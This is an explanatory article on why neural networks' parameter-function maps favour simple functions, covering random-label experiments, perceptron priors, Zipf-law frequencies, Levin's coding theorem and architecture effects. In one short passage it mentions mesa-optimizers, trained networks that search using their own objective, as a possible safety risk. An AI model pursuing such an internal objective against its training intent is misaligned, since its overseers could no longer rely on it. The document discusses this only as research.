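# Simplicity bias in the map from neural network parameters to functions

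## What is the parameter-function map?

The parameter-function map of a neural network maps each setting of the network's parameters to the function the network computes with that setting. The parameters are numbers, mostly weights that determine how strongly one unit affects the next. The function determines which output the network gives for each input. Many different settings produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings that produce them than others do. Researchers study the map because this unevenness might explain why very large networks do well on data outside their training set.

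Training usually starts from random parameters. An algorithm, most often stochastic gradient descent (SGD), runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this thousands of times. A network generalizes if it also gives correct answers on a test set of examples not used in training.

### Random labels

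Modern networks are typically overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. (*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses a cruder criterion, many more parameters than training examples.) In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters that can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each consisting of d numbers. According to classical statistics, a model that flexible should fit chance patterns in its training data and then fail on new data.

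An experiment in the same paper made the failure of this forecast hard to ignore. Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, leaving the network and training settings unchanged. A small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million parameters for 50,000 training images, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. It scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. Both runs used neither weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero during training, nor random cropping of the images. They used batch normalization, a step inside the network that holds the signals between layers to a steady scale, but a version without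 it still scored 82.00% on the test set after training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, an Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes, without being retuned for the task.

So the network can memorize its training images. Even for the true labels, then, some parameter settings get every training image right but are useless on other images. Fitting the true training labels together with random labels on additional images produces such a setting. SGD did not end up at one when trained on the true labels alone. Neither the network's size nor the set of functions it can express can explain why, because both were the same in the two runs.

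Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this is not mysterious, because much simpler models behave the same way. A polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, gives a smooth curve on smooth data and can still pass through pure noise. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that puts probabilities directly on functions, reproduces the CIFAR10 pattern. On Wilson's account, what matters is which functions a model favours before any data arrive, not how many it can express. That seems correct, but it leaves open where a network's preference comes from. In the polynomial, it comes from a penalty that someone added by hand. The Inception runs had no such penalty, so the preference must come from the design of the network, from SGD, or from both.

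### From settings to functions

The parameter-function map is a way to isolate the first of those candidates. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) define it in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Let Θ be the set of all parameter settings and F the set of all functions the network can express. The map M sends each θ in Θ to the function f_θ in F that the network computes with that setting.

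To make the functions countable, we can fix a finite list of inputs and treat a function as the row of outputs on that list. A network that takes seven bits and outputs one bit has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38). There are too many possible images to list, so *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) lists only the images in its training and test sets. Two networks that label all of those images the same way then count as computing the same function, even if they label other images differently.

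Now draw the parameters at random from a distribution P_par(θ), for instance the one that sets the weights before training. The probability that the network computes f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

The bracketed term is 1 when the setting θ produces f and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the settings that produce f, called the parameter volume of f. Over all functions, P is called the prior because it doesn't yet take any data into account. For a small network, we can estimate P by drawing a few million settings and counting how often each function appears.

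### A perceptron with two inputs

The smallest interesting case can be worked out by hand. It is a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, that has two binary inputs x₁ and x₂ and two weights w₁ and w₂. It outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. It has no bias term, which would be a constant added to the sum. The two weights are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero.

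Two binary inputs have four combinations, 00, 01, 10 and 11, so there are 16 possible functions. On 00 the weighted sum is always zero, so the output is always 0, which rules out eight of them. The outputs on 01, 10 and 11 depend on the signs of w₂, w₁ and w₁ + w₂ respectively. The sum of two positive weights cannot be negative, and the sum of two negative weights cannot be positive, which rules out two more functions and leaves six.

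| Weights that produce it | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| both negative | 0, 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | 1/4 |
| both positive | 0, 1, 1, 1 | x₁ or x₂ | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 1 | x₁ | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 0 | x₁ and not x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 1 | x₂ | 1/8 |
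| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 0 | x₂ and not x₁ | 1/8 |

The two weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point on a plane. The lines w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 0 divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin, and each wedge corresponds to a different function. Two wedges are full quarters of the plane. The other four are eighths, because the line w₁ + w₂ = 0 cuts the remaining two quarters in half. No choice of weights produces any of the other ten functions, which include "exactly one of x₁ and x₂".

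*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that for a perceptron of this kind with n inputs, the number of cases on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. With two inputs, each count from 0 to 3 therefore has probability 1/4, which matches the table. With seven inputs, "always 0" has probability 1/128, while the many functions that output 1 on exactly 64 cases have a combined probability of 1/128.

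### Adding data

Training data enter by conditioning. Call the training set S. For data without noise, a function either matches every label in S or it does not, so the probability of the labels given f, written P(S|f), is 1 or 0. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over functions:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training data. Functions that get any training label wrong have zero posterior probability. The rest keep their relative probabilities, and dividing by P(S) makes them sum to one. A procedure called guess and check samples functions exactly from this posterior without using gradients. It draws parameters at random, discards the network if it gets any training example wrong, and repeats until one fits.

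Suppose the only training example for the perceptron is that input 10 should give 1. Three of the perceptron's functions fit this example: "x₁ or x₂" with prior 1/4, and "x₁" and "x₁ and not x₂" with prior 1/8 each. Their priors sum to P(S) = 1/2, so their posteriors are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first two output 1 on the unseen input 11, so a network drawn from the posterior does so with probability 3/4. Eight of the 16 possible functions fit the example, and four of those eight output 1 on input 11, so a learner that picked uniformly among the eight would output 1 with probability 1/2.

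In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) study Boolean functions of seven binary variables and use 64 of the 128 possible inputs for training. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those 64 perfectly. As in smaller cases, a learner that chooses evenly among them does no better than chance on the other 64. A network can do better only if it is more likely to produce some of these functions than others. In the posterior, these differences in probability come entirely from the prior. Whether SGD finds functions with similar probabilities is a separate empirical question.

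### Volume under which distribution?

Even for the perceptron, plain volume is not enough to compare functions. All six wedges extend to infinity and so have infinite area, and comparing a quarter with an eighth makes sense only once a distribution sets how much each part of the plane counts. The same problem occurs in real networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that several pixels were never used in the test images of a small set of handwritten digits. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the network's behaviour on these images, so the plain volume of the region is infinite. If the settings are weighted by the distribution that initializes the network, the total is finite and the volume is a probability.

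These probabilities can be extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw of parameters would produce the trained behaviour of Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, about once in 10^360,000,000 tries. This estimate covers only the region around one trained setting, within a narrow tolerance on the outputs, and other regions may produce much the same behaviour. The argument still holds when the probabilities are this small, because the posterior depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of functions that fit the data.

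The choice of distribution can change those ratios, however, so a claim about parameter volume is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution. If w₁ and w₂ in the perceptron are both Gaussian but w₁ has ten times the spread, the probability of "x₁" rises from 1/8 to about 0.234, while that of "x₁ and not x₂" falls to about 0.016. The two functions with probability 1/4 are unaffected. In deeper networks, the effect depends on the activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input. With the common ReLU, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero, Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that widening the weight distribution barely changed the prior. With tanh, an S-shaped curve, it noticeably weakened the preference for simple functions.

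### What counts as simple

Simplicity bias is the tendency of the prior to give simple functions much more probability than complex ones. Testing for it requires a measure of simplicity. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, but no algorithm can compute it in general, so experimenters use substitutes. Valle Pérez and colleagues write a function's outputs as a string of bits and mostly use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which splits the string into "words" and is low when later parts repeat earlier ones. They also try the size of the smallest logical formula they can find for the function, and entropy, which depends only on how evenly the string divides into zeros and ones. These measures often agree, but 010101… has the highest possible entropy and a very low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Lempel-Ziv also rates the digits of π as complex,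 although a short program can print them. The two-input perceptron has an uneven prior, but it doesn't consistently favour simpler functions, since "x₁" is a simpler formula than "x₁ or x₂" and has half the volume. Finding any systematic bias therefore requires measuring larger networks.

### Stored answers and search

So far this section has covered what a network computes, but there is also the question of how it does so, and two kinds of mechanism illustrate the difference. One is a lookup solution, which stores answers case by case and has no rule for unseen cases. Networks that have fitted random labels must come close to this, because the labels follow no rule. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have perfectly memorized the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen inputs, as one would expect if the stored answers don't determine the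 outputs for other inputs.

Search, by contrast, is an internal procedure that generates candidate actions or plans, scores them and selects among them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search using an explicitly represented objective. It calls a trained network that searches using its own objective a mesa-optimizer, and warns that safety properties of the training process may not carry over to such a network.

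A network trained to find routes through mazes could store one route for every maze in its training set, or it could try out routes internally and keep the shortest that reaches the exit. Both methods fit the training data, so both survive the conditioning step, but they give different outputs on new mazes. (If they agreed on every maze, they would be the same function, and P(f) could not distinguish them; one would have to compare the volumes of the parameter settings that implement each method.) With enough training mazes, the search procedure has the shorter description, which is why some people expect a simplicity bias to favour it. But a procedure with a short description need not occupy a large region of parameter space, and an overparameterized network has plenty of room for stored routes. If nothing penalizes large weights and parameters are not scarce, would volume alone favour the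 search procedure over the stored routes?

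## How strong is the bias in untrained networks?

We can measure the bias by counting which functions random networks compute, but only if some functions turn up repeatedly, so the network has to be small. Valle Pérez and colleagues chose one with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. It can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. (They checked this, and for good reason: a network that can express only a few functions looks biased simply because the others are missing.)

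Researchers drew the network's parameters at random up to 10^10 times, without any training. Some functions came up many times. If every function were equally likely, even a sample of that size would almost certainly not contain the same function twice.

### Zipf's law

When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which probability is inversely proportional to rank. For the function at rank r,

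P(r) = 1 / (r ln N)

where N = 2^128, so ln N is about 88.7. According to this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, the second has half of that, and the hundredth has a hundredth of it. The formula has no constants to adjust, which makes the good fit more convincing. It made very little difference to the curve whether the parameters came from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution, or how wide that distribution was.

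They extrapolate from this fit to estimate that the probabilities of the 2^128 functions span 39 orders of magnitude. With 10^10 draws, the lowest nonzero frequency the experiment can measure is 10^−10, so it can show a range of at most ten orders of magnitude. The fitted curve reaches a probability of 10^−10 at around rank 10^8. Nearly all of the functions lie beyond that rank, and the estimate assumes that the same law holds for all of them, which may well be true but can't be checked by counting.

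The lowest measured probabilities are also unreliable. If a function appears once in a sample, its measured frequency is one divided by the sample size, but its true probability may be far lower. Valle Pérez and colleagues saw this distortion when they compared samples of 10^6, 10^7 and 10^8 draws, so they omitted functions that appeared only once from their plots of probability against complexity.

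If Zipf's law holds at every rank, most random networks compute a rare function, even though the most common functions are enormously more likely than the average one. Because 1/r falls so slowly, every tenfold range of ranks has about the same total probability, roughly 2.6%. Functions with a probability above 10^−10 therefore account for only about a fifth of all draws. Most draws produce a function that would probably not turn up again in another 10^10 draws.

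### Are the frequent functions simple?

An uneven prior need not favour simplicity, so Valle Pérez and colleagues compared probability with complexity. They calculated a function's Lempel-Ziv complexity by counting the words in its string of 128 outputs, reading forwards and then backwards, and multiplying the average of the two counts by log₂ 128, which is 7. A string that splits into 12 words in both directions has a complexity of 84. The two constant strings have the lowest complexity, 7.

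In a sample of 10^8 draws, all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The probabilities also stayed below a theoretical upper bound that falls exponentially with complexity. The same pattern appeared when complexity was measured by the size of the smallest logical formula found for each function, or by how often changing one or two input bits changes the output.

They also varied the depth, drawing 10^6 networks at each of five depths (zero, one, two, five and eight hidden layers of 40 units). Going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, most likely because the smaller networks could not express many of them. Networks with two hidden layers could already express nearly every function. Adding more layers shifted the distribution towards *lower* complexity, so greater depth does not necessarily weaken the bias, at least in ReLU networks of this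 size.

### From seven bits to images

Counting how often each labelling appears is impractical for images. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 random images from CIFAR10 and drew 250 random parameter settings of a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Each setting gives every image one of two labels, so there are 2^1000 possible labellings, and any particular one is very unlikely to appear twice in 250 draws unless the bias is extreme.

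Instead, they calculated the probability of each labelling, using a Gaussian process to approximate the network. An infinitely wide network with random, independent parameters is a Gaussian process, because its outputs on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. To check the approximation, they took ten MNIST images of handwritten digits and drew 10^7 random parameter settings for a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. Ten images have only 1,024 possible labellings, so they could again count how often each one occurred. The frequencies agreed very well with samples from the matching Gaussian process.

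They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of inputs that have a nearby input with a different output. Inputs to Boolean functions count as nearby if they differ in one bit, and images do if they lie within a fixed distance of each other. A function that gives all similar images the same label has a ratio near zero, while one whose decision boundaries run close to most images has a ratio near one. Among the 250 labellings, those with lower ratios had much higher probabilities.

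This is good evidence that the bias isn't limited to seven-bit functions, but it is weaker than the Boolean result. The probabilities come from an approximation that assumes infinitely wide networks, and the direct check of that approximation used ten images rather than 1,000. The critical sample ratio also captures only one aspect of simplicity, roughly how smooth a function is.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probability that an untrained network would produce exactly the labels of 10,000 training images. When they replaced more of the labels with random ones, the probability fell by many orders of magnitude. For the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, this means that the parameter settings that fit the true labels occupy a far larger volume than those that fit random labels.

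### How strong does the bias have to be?

It might seem that any prior that makes simple functions trillions of times likelier than complex ones must produce mostly simple functions. This is wrong, because there are so many more complex functions. A description of K bits can take at most 2^K forms, so the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. To find how often a random network produces a function of complexity K, we have to add up the prior over all the functions at that level:

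P(K) = sum of P(f) over all f with complexity K

If P(f) falls as 2^−K, the fall cancels the growth in the number of functions with complexity K, and P(K) is flat. If P(f) falls more slowly, P(K) rises exponentially and most of the probability is on complex functions.

An idealized example shows how sharp this condition is. Suppose complexity K runs from 0 to 127 bits, with exactly 2^K functions at each level, for a total of 2^128 − 1. The table compares three priors over these functions.

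| Fall in P(f) for each extra bit | Simplest function compared with the average | Change in P(K) for each extra bit | Share of draws from the 20 most complex levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | equally likely | doubles | over 99.999% |
| by a factor of 1.59 | about 10^25 times likelier | grows by a factor of 1.26 | 99% |
| by a factor of 2 | about 3 × 10^36 times likelier | none | 16% |

The middle prior has a very strong simplicity bias by ordinary standards, yet 99% of its draws come from the 20 most complex levels. The last prior is a form of Zipf's law. If we rank functions from simplest to most complex, level K covers ranks 2^K to 2^(K+1) − 1, and Zipf's law gives each level a total probability of about 1/128.

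### Turning the bias down

To test whether the bias affects how well trained networks generalize, an experiment needs networks with different amounts of bias. Otherwise, some other property could be responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore used tanh networks, whose bias depends on how widely their initial weights are spread.

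In a deep tanh network with small weights, the signals from two different inputs become more alike with each layer. With large weights they become less alike, even if the inputs were nearly the same. Physicists call the first regime ordered and the second chaotic. At the ordered extreme, the signals from different inputs become indistinguishable. At the chaotic extreme, where depth, width and weight spread are all infinite, Mingard and colleagues derive that outputs on different inputs are uncorrelated. Each output is then an independent fair coin toss, so all 2^m labellings of m inputs are equally likely and the prior has no bias.

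Their main experiment stays well short of that limit. They gave the network ten layers of 40 tanh units, kept the seven binary inputs, and raised the standard deviation of the weight distribution from 1 to 8. At each spread, they drew 10^8 random networks. At spread 1, the prior looked much like that of a ReLU network, and P(K), measured with Lempel-Ziv complexity, was nearly flat. At spread 8, P(K) rose steeply with complexity. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times likelier than the average function, by Mingard and colleagues' estimate, but complex functions dominated the draws, as in the middle row of the table. (This figure also has to be an extrapolation. It implies a probability of about 3 × 10^−14, and a function that rare would hardly ever appear in 10^8 draws.)

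They then trained networks from both spreads on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They did 1,000 runs for each target function, from different random starting points, using a variant of SGD that more often picks examples the network recently got wrong. On simple targets, the networks that started at spread 8 made many more errors on the test inputs. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the spread-1 networks typically learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

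In another test, with 100 training inputs, Mingard and colleagues discarded any solution whose complexity exceeded a cap. As they raised the cap, a learner that picked at random among the permitted functions made steadily more errors, because more complex functions that fitted the data were allowed. The spread-1 network's error barely changed once the cap was above the target's complexity, as the network almost never returned complex functions even when they were permitted. In 10^4 runs, it found no solution with a Lempel-Ziv complexity above about 70, while the spread-8 network found none below about 70.

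Mingard and colleagues found the same trend when they trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR10 images. Test errors increased as they widened the weight distribution or added layers. For MNIST, they also drew 20,000 untrained ten-layer networks at each of two weight spreads, 1 and 2. Even this modest increase in spread made functions with a high critical sample ratio much more common. When they randomized a quarter or half of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank.

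These experiments are the best evidence that the strength of the bias matters, but they don't isolate it, because the weight spread determines both the prior and the point from which training starts. Large initial weights might change how training works, which could hurt generalization even if the prior had no influence. Mingard and colleagues report broadly similar results with other optimizers and loss functions, so the effect is less likely to be a quirk of one algorithm, but all of those networks also start from large weights.

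Averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, every learner performs at chance on unseen inputs, so a network that does better than chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on some others. Mingard and colleagues found that a network can do worse than chance on parity, the function that is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. They also could not make the bias significantly stronger than a standard network's. A much stronger bias would not necessarily help, since complex functions would then be hard to find even when they were needed to fit the data.

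### Which parts of the network produce the bias?

The tanh results suggest that simplicity bias depends on how a network is built. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested this more widely by sampling random networks with two continuous inputs and evaluating each one on a grid of points, which gives a greyscale picture of the function. Their main measure of complexity breaks the picture into waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave, so fine speckle scores higher than a smooth gradient. They also used the order of the polynomials needed to approximate the function, and Lempel-Ziv complexity. The three measures agreed closely.

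Almost every random ReLU network computed a simple function, at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine and Gaussian units, the functions became much more complex with greater depth and with larger weights. Part of the reason is that doubling all the weights and biases going into a ReLU unit doubles its output without changing its shape. Doing the same to a tanh unit pushes more of its inputs onto the flat ends of the curve, so its output becomes more like a sudden step.

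Other architectural choices also affected complexity, though width did not. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every type of unit. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size, removed nearly all the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, increased complexity even in ReLU networks.

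Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its parameters are the strengths and phases of a fixed set of waves, so random parameters give something like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless because it has no preference among levels of complexity. Models that weren't designed as counterexamples can also lack the bias. In *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, Pointing (2024) studied quantum circuits with adjustable parameters. She proved that, with the most direct way of feeding in binary data, a circuit able to express every Boolean function has no bias. So having many adjustable parameters, or being able to express every function, isn't enough to produce a simplicity bias.

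Changing the components also changed what trained networks could learn. Teney and colleagues trained networks to report whether the sum of several whole numbers leaves a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by a fixed number M. With a smaller M, the answer alternates faster as the sum increases, which makes the target more complex. ReLU networks generalized only on the easiest of three versions, M = 10, although they fitted the training data perfectly on the other two. Some networks with other units solved all three, provided the researchers multiplied each unit's input by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for more complex targets.

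This partly answers the worry about the tanh experiments, because the constant shifts the bias without changing the size of the weights. In another test, Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones, and training did not end at a complex solution. The architecture seems to matter more than the complexity of the starting function. But some types of unit failed on the arithmetic task whatever the constant, so matching the bias to the target wasn't sufficient, and a single complexity score must leave out something important about what a network favours.

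### A follow-up that found no such pattern

The research group EleutherAI tried to reproduce these findings with a different measurement, the local-volume method of Scherlis and Belrose. The method starts at one parameter setting and moves away from it in many random directions. In each direction, it records how far the parameters can move before the network's outputs change by more than a set tolerance. It then combines these distances into a volume, weighted by a Gaussian distribution around zero. If complex functions have small parameter volumes, random networks with larger weights or more layers should have smaller local volumes, at least for units such as tanh.

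EleutherAI did not find this when they varied depth, weight size and type of unit, with 100 random networks for each combination. They then trained networks on modular addition, a task like the one above in which the network must give the remainder itself. Local volume generally shrank during training but didn't predict which networks would learn well. ReLU and GELU networks had similar volumes (GELU is a smoother relative of ReLU), but more of the GELU networks eventually learned the general rule.

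EleutherAI's result counts against an inference people often draw from the frequency and Lempel-Ziv measurements, that a random network computing a complex function must sit in a small region of parameter space. It doesn't show that those measurements were wrong, because EleutherAI did not repeat them. The local volume covers only the neighbourhood of one parameter setting, and a function could have a large total volume made up of many small regions. The local method also requires the numerical outputs to stay nearly the same, whereas the Boolean experiments depend only on which side of a threshold the outputs fall. Still, a volume-based account of simplicity bias would be better supported if the two kinds of measurement agreed.

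### Untrained transformers

In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, attention raises complexity by multiplying signals together, while layer normalization and residual connections lower it. To test the net effect, Teney and colleagues drew random weights for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gave it one random token (a word or piece of a word), and had it generate 100 more, always taking the highest-scoring token. They repeated this 1,000 times, with new weights each time. The sequences had fairly low Lempel-Ziv complexity on average. Replacing the model's GELU units with ReLU lowered the complexity further, and replacing them with tanh or sine units raised it, much as in the small networks.

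This is a much looser measurement than the Boolean one. Each random network contributes a single sequence, which reveals little about the function it computes on other inputs. Always choosing the top-scoring token may also exaggerate the effect, because a token that consistently scored even slightly higher than the others would produce a long run of repeats. The experiment shows that a transformer's components affect the complexity of its untrained output in familiar ways, but it doesn't estimate how P(f) falls with complexity, so it can't show whether P(K) is flat.

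More recent work has measured simplicity in large models after training. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) follow a network's output along straight lines between pairs of data points and score how strongly it bends. In image classifiers, including vision transformers, lower scores were associated with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. But a trained network's simplicity also reflects its data and training algorithm, so we cannot tell from these scores how much of that simplicity was already in the prior.

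## Why would simple functions take up more parameter volume?

The most general explanation is that simple functions leave more of the parameters free. Computer programs show this most clearly. Suppose every program is a string of exactly 100 bits, and the computer stops reading at the end of the instructions. If a program needs only 30 bits, the other 70 can take any values, so 2^70 of the strings do the same thing. A program that needs 90 bits has only 2^10 equivalents, so a random string is 2^60 times more likely to contain the first program than the second. In general, a program of length l has probability 2^−l, however long the strings are.

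Neural networks have unused parameters too. If the weights leading out of a hidden unit are all zero, the weights leading into it can take any values. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a more general "embedding principle": the training error of a wide network, as a function of its parameters, contains every critical point (a setting where the slope is zero) of every narrower network. A solution that needs only a few units therefore also exists in the wide network, with the other units left over. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a broad class of changes that preserve the function reduce to adding, duplicating and rescaling internal features, and that larger networks allow more freedom in such changes.

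The analogy with programs isn't exact, though. A random weight is almost never exactly zero, so a spare unit adds volume only if a small weight doesn't change the function or if the unit is inactive over a whole region of settings. A ReLU unit is inactive when its weighted sum is negative on every input, and its outgoing weights then don't matter. Redundancy also has to differ between functions to produce a bias, and some of it is common to nearly all of them. For example, reordering 40 hidden units gives about 8 × 10^47 equivalent settings for simple and complex functions alike, so this factor cancels when we compare them.

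### The coding theorem

Leonid Levin proved a precise version of the padding argument in 1974, now called the coding theorem. It concerns a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, which receives random bits as its program. If K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of an output x, the probability of x satisfies

2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + constant)

The lower bound is the contribution of the shortest program. The upper bound is harder to prove, because there might be so many longer programs for x that they outweigh the shortest one. Levin showed that they can add no more than a constant factor.

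A neural network is not a universal computer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for ordinary maps, such as the one from an RNA sequence to its folded shape. Suppose we can describe a map in 50 bits, and that a random input produces the output x with probability 1/1024. We can then describe x as follows:

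1. Write a program that runs the map on every possible input and records how often each output appears. The program may take an absurdly long time to run, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only its length, which is about 50 bits here.
2. Give each output a binary codeword, with shorter codewords for more frequent outputs. A standard method gives x a codeword of 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, which is 11.
3. Use the program and the codeword together to pick out x.

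So x has a complexity of at most about 61 bits, plus a small constant. An output with a complexity of 200 bits would need a codeword of about 150 bits, so its probability could be at most about 2^−149. A simple map cannot produce a complex output often, because the map and a short codeword would then be a short description of that output.

For practical use, Dingle and colleagues replace K(x) with a computable estimate K̃(x), such as Lempel-Ziv complexity:

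P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. (Valle Pérez and colleagues write +b, but the constant can have either sign.) With b = 0, a good default value for a is log₂ of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest complexity among them. The bound at the most complex output then equals the average probability over all possible outputs.

This form is an approximation supported by experiments, and Dingle and colleagues give five conditions for it. The map must be simple and nonlinear, have many possible outputs, and have far more inputs than outputs. It must also not produce many pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, because the estimate K̃(x) overestimates their complexity.

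Dingle and colleagues use a 32 × 32 matrix of random entries, each either 1 or −1, to show why simplicity bias requires a simple map. The map multiplies a string of 32 bits by the matrix and turns each of the 32 results into a 1 or a 0, depending on its sign. Some outputs are far more frequent than others, but their frequency is unrelated to their complexity. The matrix takes 1,024 bits to specify, so it can favour complicated 32-bit strings. Simplicity bias appeared when they instead built the matrix by shifting a single, very regular row.

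That calculation is much like one layer of a neural network, but in the parameter-function map the weights are the random input. The architecture is fixed and a short program can describe it, so Valle Pérez and colleagues conclude that the map is simple enough. This works well for Boolean functions, whose inputs are also easy to list. For labellings of 1,000 photographs, the map includes the photographs, which take far more bits to specify than the labels. The bound then limits only how complex the labels can be once the photographs are known.

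### What the bound leaves open

The bound does not prove that any map is biased. A map that gives every output the same probability, as tanh networks do at the chaotic extreme, also satisfies it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument shows only what a bias must look like if there is one. Functions with much more than the average probability must be simple, but there may not be any such functions.

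It is also only an upper bound, so a simple function can have a tiny volume. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes having many simple but improbable outputs as a signature of simplicity bias in real maps. Even together, these outputs make up only a small share of random draws. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* attributes their low probability to the inputs that produce them, which must be unusually simple.

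Outputs at least d bits below the bound 2^−K(x) together make up only about 2^−d of the draws, or about one in a million when d = 20. To see why, let the inputs be strings of N bits, and suppose the probability of x is 2^d times smaller than 2^−K(x). Few inputs then produce x, so we can specify any one of them in about N − d bits by describing x and giving the input's position in the list of inputs that produce x. At most about 2^(N−d) of the 2^N inputs have descriptions that short.

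This is reassuring about a typical random network but not about a particular task, because the function we want the network to learn may be one of the simple functions that have low probability under the prior.

### Theorems about particular networks

To prove that a bias exists, we have to analyze a specific network. Mingard and colleagues did this for a single layer in 2019, proving that a perceptron is equally likely to produce every possible count of inputs mapped to 1. In their proof, they first draw the sizes of the n weights and then their signs. All 2^n sign patterns are equally likely, so they only need to show that each pattern gives a different count.

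Let N be the set of negative weights. An input's weighted sum is positive if the positive weights it switches on outweigh the negative ones. If we flip the input's bits at the positions in N, the condition becomes that the weights now switched on have a larger total size than all the weights in N. So the number of inputs with a positive sum is the number of subsets of the weights whose total size is larger than that of N. If we rank all 2^n subsets by total size, each has a different number of subsets above it, so as N ranges over these subsets, every count from 0 to 2^n − 1 occurs exactly once.

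Each possible count of inputs mapped to 1 has the same total probability, 2^−n, so a function's average share depends on how many other functions have the same count. "Always 0" is the only function with a count of 0, so it gets the full 2^−n. The n functions that map exactly one input to 1 average 2^−n/n each, and functions with counts near the middle average far less. This biases the map towards low-entropy functions, whose outputs are split unevenly between zeros and ones.

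Low entropy also limits the size of a function's logical formula, because we can always write the formula by listing the inputs that give the less common output. Mingard and colleagues use this to show that, with seven inputs, at least a tenth of random perceptrons compute functions with formulas of fewer than 90 connectives. They estimate that only about 4 in a trillion of all 2^128 functions have formulas that short. This comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because a seven-input perceptron can express at most 2^49 functions, and most of the functions it can't express are complex.

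Simplicity bias also appears among functions with the same entropy. Of those that map exactly 64 of the 128 inputs to 1, the most frequent are 0101… and the six others like it, each of which copies one input bit. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this is because simple functions leave the parameters freer. Each function corresponds to a cone in the space of weights, bounded by linear conditions such as w₁ > w₂ + w₃. Complex functions typically need more of these conditions, and each extra condition reduces the cone's volume. The researchers argue for this from small cases, but don't prove it in general. Unlike the result in the theorem about counts, the probabilities of individual functions with the same count depend on the shape of the weight distribution, and uniform weights produce less simplicity bias among these functions than Gaussian ones.

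For infinitely wide ReLU networks without bias terms, Mingard and colleagues prove that adding a layer never raises the average entropy and usually lowers it. In very deep networks, the two constant functions take up nearly all the probability, so the simplicity bias is very strong but not useful. They also found that a perceptron has no bias towards low entropy if its inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, because every input then has an opposite that gets the opposite output, so exactly half the outputs are 1. The bias returns as layers are added.

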